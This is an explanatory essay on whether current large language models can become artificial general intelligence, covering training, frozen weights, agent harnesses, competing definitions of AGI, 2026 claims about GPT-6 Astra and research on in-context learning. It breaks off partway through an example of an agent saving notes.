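# Whether current generative AI can reach artificial general intelligence

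## How a generative model is made and used, and the two arguments about it

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or actions after training on large collections of examples. The best known are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can ever become AGI, and much of the disagreement depends on which definition they use. Some argue that LLMs cannot, because an LLM stops learning when its developer releases it and has no goals of its own. Others reply that a machine will take over a job if it does the work adequately and costs less than a worker's wage, regardless of how it works internally. Both arguments rest on facts about how people build and run these models.

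### Training

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise. Training adjusts them to make the output useful, and everything the model retains from training is stored in them.

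The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the network a stretch of text without the token that comes next. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", a probability of 0.01 for "Paris" gives an error of about 4.6, while 0.9 gives about 0.1. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the error. This repeats with other text, over trillions of tokens. People don't have to label the answers, since the text already contains them. Critics describe pretraining as imitation because the target is always what some person wrote.

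The training text has to be broad. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026) that OpenAI's early model GPT-1 trained on about a billion words of mostly literary text, and that its skill carried over poorly to other kinds of writing. He said generalisation began with GPT-2, for which the developers gathered pages from all over the web. The supply of web text has since run short. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, says in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that to make a model competent in a particular programming language or a niche of medicine, laboratories now find or generate text on the subject, clean it, remove duplicates, paraphrase it and train on the result.

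A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates whole answers, people or programs score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring sequences of tokens more probable and low-scoring ones less so. People can score answers by judging which are better. In mathematics and programming, a program can score them by comparing the result with a known solution or by running the code. For skills such as using a web browser, Ng writes, developers build "RL gyms", simulated environments in which the model repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks.

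Amodei says that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with the length of RL training, so each doubling adds roughly the same number of points, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks. RL changes the weights, as pretraining does, but it trains the model to reach a result instead of to match a sentence that somebody wrote, so the model can get there by a route that appears in no training text.

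### Release and use

When training ends, the developer copies the weights onto servers and stops changing them. The model is then static, or frozen. The news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn* that a user who praises an answer in a chat doesn't change the weights. Developers freeze the model because, if every user's feedback altered it, hostile users could teach it racism, and even well-meaning ones would probably erase some of its earlier training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

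The context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time, does change during use. A question enters the window as a string of tokens. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one of the more likely ones and adds it to the end of the window, and the network runs again on the longer text, building the answer one token at a time. Many models first generate a long stretch of working, which also stays in the window and affects what follows. Windows have grown a great deal, and several companies now offer between one and two million tokens. Transformer equates two million tokens with about 25 novels.

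Suppose a user asks an LLM when her firm's third quarter ends, and it answers 30 September. She tells it that the firm's financial year starts in April, so the third quarter ends on 31 December. For the rest of the conversation the model gets the firm's quarters right, because her correction is in the context window and affects the probability of every later token. The next morning she asks again in a new conversation, and the model answers 30 September. The new window does not contain her correction, and the earlier conversation did not change the model's weights.

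There are two ways to carry the correction over. The software can save a note ("financial year starts in April") in an external memory, such as a file or database, and paste it into the window of each new conversation. The model then answers correctly until somebody deletes the note. Or the developer can include the conversation in the training data of a later version. The correction then has some effect on the weights, diluted by everyone else's conversations. According to the AI researcher Khurram Javed in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Cursor, which makes a code editor, does something like this for its autocomplete model, collecting data from many users and then updating the weights in one batch. Javed complains that he would like to teach his own copy something specific without having to compete with 100,000 other people.

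### From model to agent

By itself, the model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, manages its context window and runs it in a loop. A model in a harness is an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code, which works on software projects, is one example.

The loop is simple enough to follow in a small case. A programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test.

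1. The harness puts the request into the window, together with a list of the tools on offer: read a file, edit a file, run a command.
2. The model generates text in an agreed format that amounts to "run the test".
3. The harness recognises the format, runs the test and pastes the error message into the window.
4. The model, whose input now includes the error message, generates an edit to one of the files. The harness makes the edit and runs the test again.
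5. The cycle repeats until the test passes, the model generates a message that the work is finished, or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

When a long task fills the context window, the harness replaces older material with a summary or has the model write notes to a file that it can read later. An agent can take a great many actions this way, with the results of each one affecting the next, but its weights do not change.

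### The no-path argument

People who think LLMs have no path to AGI base their argument on the features just described. The argument has four premises, and the name of the later section that tests each one is in italics.

1. The developer trains the model once, and its weights then stay fixed. (*Changing the weights after deployment*)
2. A system with fixed weights cannot learn from experience. (*Learning while the weights stay fixed*)
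3. A system trained to imitate has no goals, and so cannot make decisions. (*Goals and decisions*)
4. General intelligence requires both learning from experience and making decisions. (*What counts as artificial general intelligence*)

The conclusion is that a static, imitation-trained model cannot become AGI, however large it is. The strength of this claim depends on how much a developer can change the system before it counts as a different kind of system, a question covered in *What it means to say that current methods have no path*.

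Premise 4 requires both abilities, so the conclusion follows if either is missing. Premises 1 and 2 together support the conclusion, and premise 3 supports it separately, so an opponent has to rebut both arguments or reject premise 4. The sides also disagree about the wording of two premises. In the example of the financial year, the model used the correction for as long as the conversation lasted. Javed calls this a change in the model's state and denies that it is learning, while others call it in-context learning and consider it a form of learning. The phrase "trained to imitate" in premise 3 plainly fits pretraining, but the sides dispute whether it still fits a model after months of training with rewards.

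The argument's most prominent proponent is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, who has started a company, Oak Lab, with Javed. He made the case at length in Patel's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), including the claim that an LLM has no goal and therefore no standard for judging one output better than another. For the learning half of premise 4, he relies on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. On this view, no training can supply in advance the particulars of one job, such as its clients, its office and what the people there like, so whoever does the job has to learn them while doing it.

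Sutton and Javed do not object to neural networks or pretraining. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can pretrain as much as they want, and that the disagreement is only about what happens afterwards. Sutton calls LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and estimates that language makes up 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence.

Others hold parts of the argument. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states premises 1 and 2 plainly: training ends, the developer deploys the model, and it learns nothing after that. In *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss says AGI requires incremental, real-time learning. Patel regards the lack of continual learning (lasting improvement from experience during use, without the loss of earlier abilities) as a huge problem, but in his conversation with Sutton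 he kept asking why an LLM could not be the starting point for a system that has it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also denies that scaling LLMs will lead to human-level AI. His reasons have more to do with how a system represents the physical world.

Three-quarters of 475 AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*. But the question was about scaling, and a person can doubt that scaling will produce AGI without accepting any of the four premises.

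### The good-enough view

The opposing view starts from the work. It has three premises, again with the section that tests each.

1. AGI matters for the work it does. (*What counts as artificial general intelligence*)
2. Work requires only as much understanding as the task demands. (*Understanding and models of the world*)
3. A system that does the work adequately for less than a person costs will replace the person. (*Good enough for the task and cheaper than a person*)

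A model that neither learns nor decides as people do could therefore still bring about most of what people hope for or fear from AGI.

OpenAI's definition of AGI includes the first premise: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Budwell's *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, 2025). *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), from the blog 4gravitons, defends this usage by comparison with the word processor. Processing words once took a great deal of labour by specialised workers, most of them women, and the machine transformed that labour even though firms still pay people to write. On this account, AGI may make little sense as a scientific goal but good sense as a name for a technology that covers enough of the tasks now done by human intelligence.

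For the second premise, the think tank RethinkX argues in *Myth* that an economy consists of specific tasks, and that a robot can fold laundry or weld a seam without general intelligence, so a collection of narrow systems would be enough. For the third, an essay from Kennesaw State University (2025) describes a company that chose the less powerful of two software platforms because it met the company's needs and cost less, and applies the same reasoning to AI that falls well short of AGI. As for the money at stake, Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments with the aim of automating all labour, puts annual wages at about $18 trillion for American workers and about $60 trillion worldwide, in a plan that TheZvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*.

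In *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI* (2026), the technology writer Daniel Miessler proposes separate names for what the two camps are discussing. "Soft AGI" is a product that emulates general learning well enough to replace knowledge workers, and "Hard AGI" is a technology that really has human-level generality. With this distinction, a person can accept both the no-path argument about Hard AGI and the good-enough view about Soft AGI.

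Amodei comes close to the good-enough view from inside the industry. He finds it puzzling that models need far more text than any human ever sees, but says this probably doesn't matter because a trained model adapts well within a long context window. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further and expects continued scaling to yield something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, quoted in Transformer, that LLMs would still transform the world even if they lacked continual learning and stayed at about their present level. Ng dismisses as hype both the idea that LLMs will lead to AGI within a few years and the idea that they are good only for demonstrations. He expects many more years of piecemeal work.

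## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Premise 4 of the no-path argument is about what a mind needs to be general, while premise 1 of the good-enough view is about how valuable a machine is to its users. Both premises can be true if the two sides mean different things by AGI, as they often do.

The term is older than the companies that now use it. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a few researchers who wanted to build thinking machines used it for their goal in the 1990s, when the rest of the field thought the idea disreputable. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that people considered anyone who talked that way "a nutcase". Businesses adopted the term later, and many people now use it for a machine that surpasses humans. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that AI still lacks essential faculties by others.

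Most current definitions of artificial general intelligence are based on the work a system does, the range of things it is good at, or how efficiently it learns something new.

### Work

The economic definition quoted earlier, from OpenAI's charter, requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out, the system must therefore be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing every action. The definition does not consider how the system acquired its skill.

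The charter's wording is ambiguous. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Physical work seems to count, since nursing and building are economically valuable, though people at AI companies often talk as if an AGI need only work at a computer. The charter also sets a higher standard than the good-enough view. A system that did mediocre work for a tenth of a salary could put many people out of a job without outperforming any of them.

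OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 contract reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit (the newsletter Tech Trenches, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*). In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object to treating economic value as a sign of general intelligence, because the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

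### Breadth

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" in 2023. They rate a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. To count as general, it has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels, from no AI at level 0 to superhuman at level 5, where the system outperforms every human. Between these, a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme. It lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat champions at chess and Go, as virtuoso narrow AI and gives no example of virtuoso AGI.

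A system can do well on one scale and badly on the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the first LLMs were barely articulate but general. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had therefore already arrived. He says predicting the next word takes a lot of knowledge about the world, so a system trained only to do that can attempt an open-ended set of other tasks. He is right if generality requires no minimum standard of performance, but few people in the present dispute use the word so loosely.

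Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a machine that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results by finding which abilities correlate. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a weight of 10 per cent, and adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. A system that passes every test scores 100 per cent and counts as an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

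| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests resemble ordinary office tasks, such as recalling the name of a person met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. A model that begins every conversation with an empty context window fails them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage could still be badly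 impaired, so they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

It is less clear whether a system could earn the missing points by using an external memory. The sample questions only require it to give the right answer a day or a week later, which it could often do with a well-kept file of notes. But Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and search over stored documents "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness, and suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. They also leave the grading to anyone who wants to do it, so two careful graders could give the same system quite different marks for memory.

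The total depends on other judgements too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, notes that the psychological theory was not devised to judge AI, but that AI researchers chose how to adapt and weight the tests and where to set the pass mark. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with more capable models, so the 57 per cent is a poor guide to what the best systems would score now. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, takes a similar approach, building on "Levels of AGI" with a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

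### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is only the output of intelligence, and that developers can raise a program's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited data.

He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes account of what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on (the generalisation difficulty). In outline, for tasks on which a system reaches the required level of skill, his formula comes to:

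intelligence = the average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Suppose two systems become equally skilled at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. If neither designer built in any knowledge of the game, the first system is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

Chollet argues that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense. People are excellent at finding their way in two dimensions, worse in three and nearly helpless in four. They can quickly find a near-shortest route through a small set of points, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. He treats intelligence as a matter of degree within a range of tasks, and holds that the human range is the only one people can sensibly test. On this view, AGI would be a system that learns new skills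 across that range about as efficiently as a person does.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, applies a similar standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. LLMs do not meet this standard during pretraining, which takes trillions of tokens. They may do better afterwards, when a user describes a new task in the context window, and Chollet's definition allows learning the task this way to count as acquiring a skill.

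*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form with nearly the same title as Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. One test case would be a system that could learn anything but had not yet learned anything.

### Four test cases

That system is one of four cases whose classification depends on the definition used. Another is a model that does every remote job better than people but whose weights never change. The cardiologist in the table is excellent at her own work and ordinary at everything else.

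In 1953, when Henry Molaison was 27, a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. For the rest of his life, he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events.

| Case | Work (OpenAI) | Breadth (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Efficiency at learning (Chollet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model that does every remote job | Yes, if remote jobs are most of the valuable work | Only if its notes count as long-term memory | Unknown, since training may have supplied every skill |
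| Fast learner that knows nothing yet | Not yet | No | Yes |
| Henry Molaison | No | No | To a reduced degree |
| Cardiologist | No | Probably not quite | Yes |

The static model shows that the two sides are asking different questions. An employer who could hire it would have no reason to ask whether it was intelligent. Chollet would ask how it would handle a new job that nobody had trained it for. If it needed thousands of examples to learn that job, he would attribute its earlier success to its developer's budget.

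The cardiologist fails the economic test because no single person outperforms humans at most work. She probably also falls a little short of 100 per cent on the test of breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score takes more than a university degree. It requires mastery of every dimension they test, including mental rotation and keeping a musical beat. The cardiologist differs from a narrow program like AlphaGo because she could retrain as a lawyer.

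Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar point on Patel's podcast in November 2025. He said that a human being is not an AGI if the term means a system that already knows how to do everything. People have a foundation of skills but lack an enormous amount of knowledge, and they learn the rest on the job. He thinks the success of pretraining encouraged that idea of AGI, because more pretraining made models better at nearly everything at once. He imagines an advanced system as more like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

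Sutskever's point counts against any definition that requires a system to be already expert in every field, since no human meets it. But it doesn't show that a machine has to learn on the job to be useful. People learn on the job partly because nobody can learn every profession beforehand, whereas pretraining teaches a model a good deal of several professions.

Molaison is a harder case for the no-path argument. After the operation he could converse and reason, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. Most people who met him would have called him generally intelligent, yet he could not learn from experience in the way an employer would need. After months of simple assembly work at a rehabilitation centre, he could not describe the job. A static model without external memory is like him in some ways. It has a large stock of old knowledge and a working memory, but it retains nothing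 new from one day to the next.

A defender of premise 4 can reply that Molaison did learn some things. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, and over three days he became good at it, though each day he had no memory of having tried before. So his brain still changed with practice, which a frozen model's weights do not. The defender can also say that Molaison needed other people to look after him, and that a system in his condition couldn't run anything on its own. Both replies are fair, but they weaken the premise. If he was generally intelligent, then general intelligence can survive the loss of most learning about facts and events, so it must require something narrower than "learning from experience".

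### The claims of 2026

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast, "I think we've achieved AGI". Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Fridman had just defined AGI as a system able to do your job, including starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang kept the $1 billion figure but dropped most of the other requirements. "You said a billion," he replied, "and you didn't say forever." He had in mind an agent that creates a popular app that people use for a couple of months before it "kind of dies away". He said the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero.

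By Fridman's definition, then, Huang's answer for his own job was no. He affirmed only that an AI agent might have one brief commercial success, which is compatible with almost any opinion about how general AI is. Twin Cities News Talk's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported that he repeated his claim that AGI had arrived in September, about OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra, which uses Nvidia's chips. TechSpot pointed out the conflict of interest in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

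Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more precise about AGI earlier in the year than at Astra's launch. According to R&D World, he said then that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to thinking AGI was here. He defined it by breadth, as an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do at a computer, even if its abilities remained "jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at some basic ones.

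At the briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide for themselves, and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly made a similar point days earlier, calling AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

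*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compares the announcement with the charter's definition, and by that standard OpenAI has not made its case. Its launch materials did not formally claim AGI, and Tech Trenches points out that they also omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. Business Standard reports that the published results include 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores suggest a system that can attempt many tasks on a screen but still often fails, which is fairly close to Brockman's earlier definition. Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, impressed many people, but the organisation that runs the test said the score did not prove AGI.

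Goertzel has been using Astra, and told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He sees that as a reason not to call it artificial general intelligence. An employer using the charter's definition might disagree, since doing the same work faster is one way to outperform a person.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, rejects the claims on other grounds. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators" that benefit from people's readiness to see a mind in anything that talks. He listed blunders, such as failing to label the parts of an elephant, and said they happen because these systems often go wrong outside their training data, a weakness he says he first described in 1998. The blunders date from models that are now old, and newer ones may well avoid them,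 but his underlying complaint still applies because it is about how well a system generalises, which Chollet also wants to measure.

Marcus also argues that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, so a single mechanism for predicting sequences can't reproduce it. This is a weaker objection to AGI, since none of the definitions requires a single mechanism and an agent can already use other programs. He doubts that AGI is the right goal for now, and prefers specialised systems like AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules. But he also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so he evidently considers the idea clear enough to measure.

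Yann LeCun rejects the term "artificial general intelligence". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to people only because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them. He prefers to talk about human-level or advanced machine intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised, but he would keep the term and state the range of tasks it covers. Renaming the goal wouldn't settle premise 4, since one could still ask whether human-level AI has to learn from experience.

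### Whether premise 4 is true by definition

Premise 4 says that general intelligence requires both learning from experience and making decisions. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning, so the claim about learning is true by definition. It is also true under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which a system that stores no long-term memories cannot score above 90 per cent. "Levels of AGI" has a weaker requirement, with learning new skills as one of many tasks.

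Some recent papers make the requirement part of what counts as AGI. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists continual learning and learning from limited data among the problems that any plausible AGI would have solved. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reserves "genuine AGI" for systems that can expand their capabilities autonomously, transfer them across domains and make robust decisions over long periods, which covers both halves of the premise.

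Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, whether an AGI must keep learning after training is an empirical question. If most paid work requires only what a model learned in training and what it can keep in its notes, a model that learns nothing further could be an AGI. Sutton's big world hypothesis predicts that training and notes will not be enough. By Agüera y Arcas's loose standard, an AGI does not need to keep learning, since the LLMs of 2023 already qualify.

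The second half depends on what "deciding" means. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" requires a system to choose its next step without instruction. Hendrycks and colleagues give one point out of 100 for planning, and GPT-5 earned it. None of the three families requires a system to have its own goals, which Sutton says LLMs lack.

Even where the learning half is true by definition, the no-path argument still depends on premise 2, that a system with fixed weights cannot learn from experience. Chollet's definition concerns how much practice a system needs before it can do something new, and Hendrycks and colleagues test whether it can recall days later what it was told. Neither definition requires the weights to change. A model with fixed weights that met both standards by using its context window and a file of notes would satisfy premise 4 and refute premise 2.

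## Learning while the weights stay fixed

Premise 2 of the no-path argument says that a system with fixed weights cannot learn from experience. Whether this is true depends on what "system" means. A deployed agent consists of its weights, which stay the same, its state (the context window and any external memory), which changes all the time, and the harness that connects them. The usual evidence for the premise is that the weights don't change, but the premise is about the whole agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) observes that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean its weights and sometimes the whole workflow around it, and that whether the model knows it can depend on which they mean.

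### Two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one pays a coin on 30 per cent of pulls and the right one on 60 per cent. A short computer program plays the machine without being given these odds. It has four counters, which start at zero and record the pulls and coins for each lever. The program first pulls each lever ten times. After that it pulls whichever lever has paid more coins per pull, except that every tenth pull goes to the other lever in case the early results were a fluke.

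After 20 pulls, the counters might show three coins from the left lever and six from the right. The program now mostly pulls the right lever, and its earnings rise from about 45 coins per hundred pulls to about 57. If somebody swaps the levers, the program will switch too, though slowly, because new results take time to outweigh the old counts. If somebody resets the counters to zero, the program has to start again, even though its text has stayed the same throughout.

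Researchers in reinforcement learning call this a bandit problem and call programs like this one learning algorithms. Khurram Javed, who describes in-context learning as a mere change of state, could say the same of this program, because its counters changed and its code didn't. But the code that trains an LLM doesn't change either. Gradient descent is a fixed procedure that changes a very large set of stored numbers, and nobody takes that as a reason to deny that it learns.

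So a system can learn even though part of it is fixed. How much it can learn depends on what the changing part can record and what the fixed part can do with that record. The lever program could never learn that the right lever pays only after a pull of the left one, because none of its counters records the order of pulls. An LLM's context window can record far more than four counters can, because it can hold anything people can write down.

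### What a frozen model with a memory can compute

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that an existing LLM with an external memory can in principle carry out any computation without any change to its weights. Without the memory, some computations are beyond the model because it reads a limited length of text and so has only a limited number of possible inputs.

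In Schuurmans's set-up, the memory is a list of names with a value stored under each. One entry holds the next prompt. Simple software fetches the prompt, fills in any stored values it mentions and sends it to the model. The software then stores any assignments it finds in the model's output, such as a new value for cell 42. One assignment replaces the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the prompt entry reads "halt". Schuurmans restricted the software to basic pattern matching so that it couldn't do the difficult part itself.

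He used this set-up to imitate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. A universal one can imitate every other, so with enough tape and time it can run any program. Schuurmans chose one with 15 states and two symbols, and wrote a prompt for each state. Under one of its rules, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves one cell to the right and goes into state B. If the head is at cell 42, the correct output for this rule writes 0 in that cell, raises the head's position to 43 and makes the prompt for state B the next instruction.

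The rules cover 29 cases. Schuurmans tested all of them on Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, set to always choose the most probable token, and the output was correct each time. Every step of any run is one of those cases, so the imitation stays exact however long the run is. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the result to a model without external memory, provided it can generate unlimited text.

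Any learning procedure, including gradient descent, is a computation, so some set of prompts would make a frozen model with enough memory carry it out. The strict form of premise 2 is therefore false.

The proof doesn't establish how long this would take, though. Each call to a model with 540 billion weights moved the imaginary head by one cell, which is hopelessly slow for useful learning. Schuurmans also had to supply the program himself. Some LLMs he tried failed altogether, and he couldn't get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". Universality isn't a sign of intelligence either, since Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, is universal in a slightly weaker sense.

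Sunehag distinguishes "grasp", the performance a system can reach with a given amount of work, from "grind", success that takes a lot of work. A chess novice may need long calculation to understand a position that an expert understands almost at once. Schuurmans showed that a frozen model can learn by grinding. Whether it can learn efficiently depends on what training has put into the weights.

### How a network can learn from examples in its window

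According to Transformer, OpenAI first demonstrated in 2020, with GPT-3, that an LLM could pick up a task from text in its context window. A user could show it a few examples and it would continue the pattern. This ability, called in-context learning, was puzzling because the network's weights did not change between the first example and the last.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out one way it can happen. They used linear regression, the task of finding a multiplier W that turns each input x into the right answer y. In general x and y are lists of numbers and W is a table of them. A conventional program starts with a guess for W and measures its error over N examples:

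L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

It then takes a step of gradient descent, which changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

where η is the size of the step. If the first guess is W = 0, the change becomes (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The prediction for a new input x′ after one step is therefore

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x′)

The program compares the new input with each old one, multiplies each old answer by the strength of the match, and adds up the results.

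An attention layer computes the same sum. Attention is the main component of the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. For each token, the layer computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from every token it has access to. It then adds up those tokens' "values", giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. If the keys are the old inputs, the values are the old answers and the query is the new input, the layer's output is the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

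This is easy to check in a small case where the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3, and η is 0.4.

- Gradient descent gives ΔW = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.
- Attention compares 3 with the old inputs and gets matches of 3 and 6. Multiplied by the old answers, these become 6 and 24. The total is 30, and 0.2 × 30 = 6.

The layer has in effect learned to double the input, although none of its weights has changed. The step size happens to be exactly right for these examples. A different step size would make the answer too high or too low, and harder problems need several steps.

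von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training produces such a layer or whether it exists only on paper. They trained a single attention layer on a stream of random regression tasks, never repeating one, and compared it with gradient descent on 10,000 new tasks. The predictions were almost the same. After a correction for scale, so were the trained weights and the ones they had worked out by hand. Networks with several attention layers did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched an improved version of it. When the researchers added the other kind of layer found in transformers, the network could learn curves such as sine waves.

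So learning happened at two speeds. Slow learning during training put a learning procedure, including a suitable step size, into the weights. Fast learning, which Premise 2 rules out, then happened each time the network processed a new set of examples.

This was an early result on small networks and simple problems. The main construction leaves out softmax, a step in standard attention that turns the matches into proportions, and the results agreed less closely with gradient descent when the researchers put softmax back. They expected their mechanism to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) summarises later proofs that transformers can also carry out other standard statistical methods in context, such as ridge regression and Lasso, but it questions whether plain self-attention suits in-context learning in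 general tasks. It is still unclear how much of this carries over to a large model reading a company's records.

### How an agent keeps notes

By 2026 many researchers were studying learning in the software around the network as well as in the network itself. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes older research as assuming that learning happens in a training stage, through gradient descent, and is stored in the weights. The survey also counts lasting changes to an agent's memory, skill library and working rules as learning. Letting a model think for longer may improve one answer, but it usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards.

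Notes are the commonest way to make something last. Suppose an agent maintains a company's billing software.

1. The agent finds by trial and error that the tests fail unless it restarts the database first. The failed attempts and the successful one are all in the context window.
2. The model generates a command to save a note, "restart the database before testing", and the harness writes it to a file.
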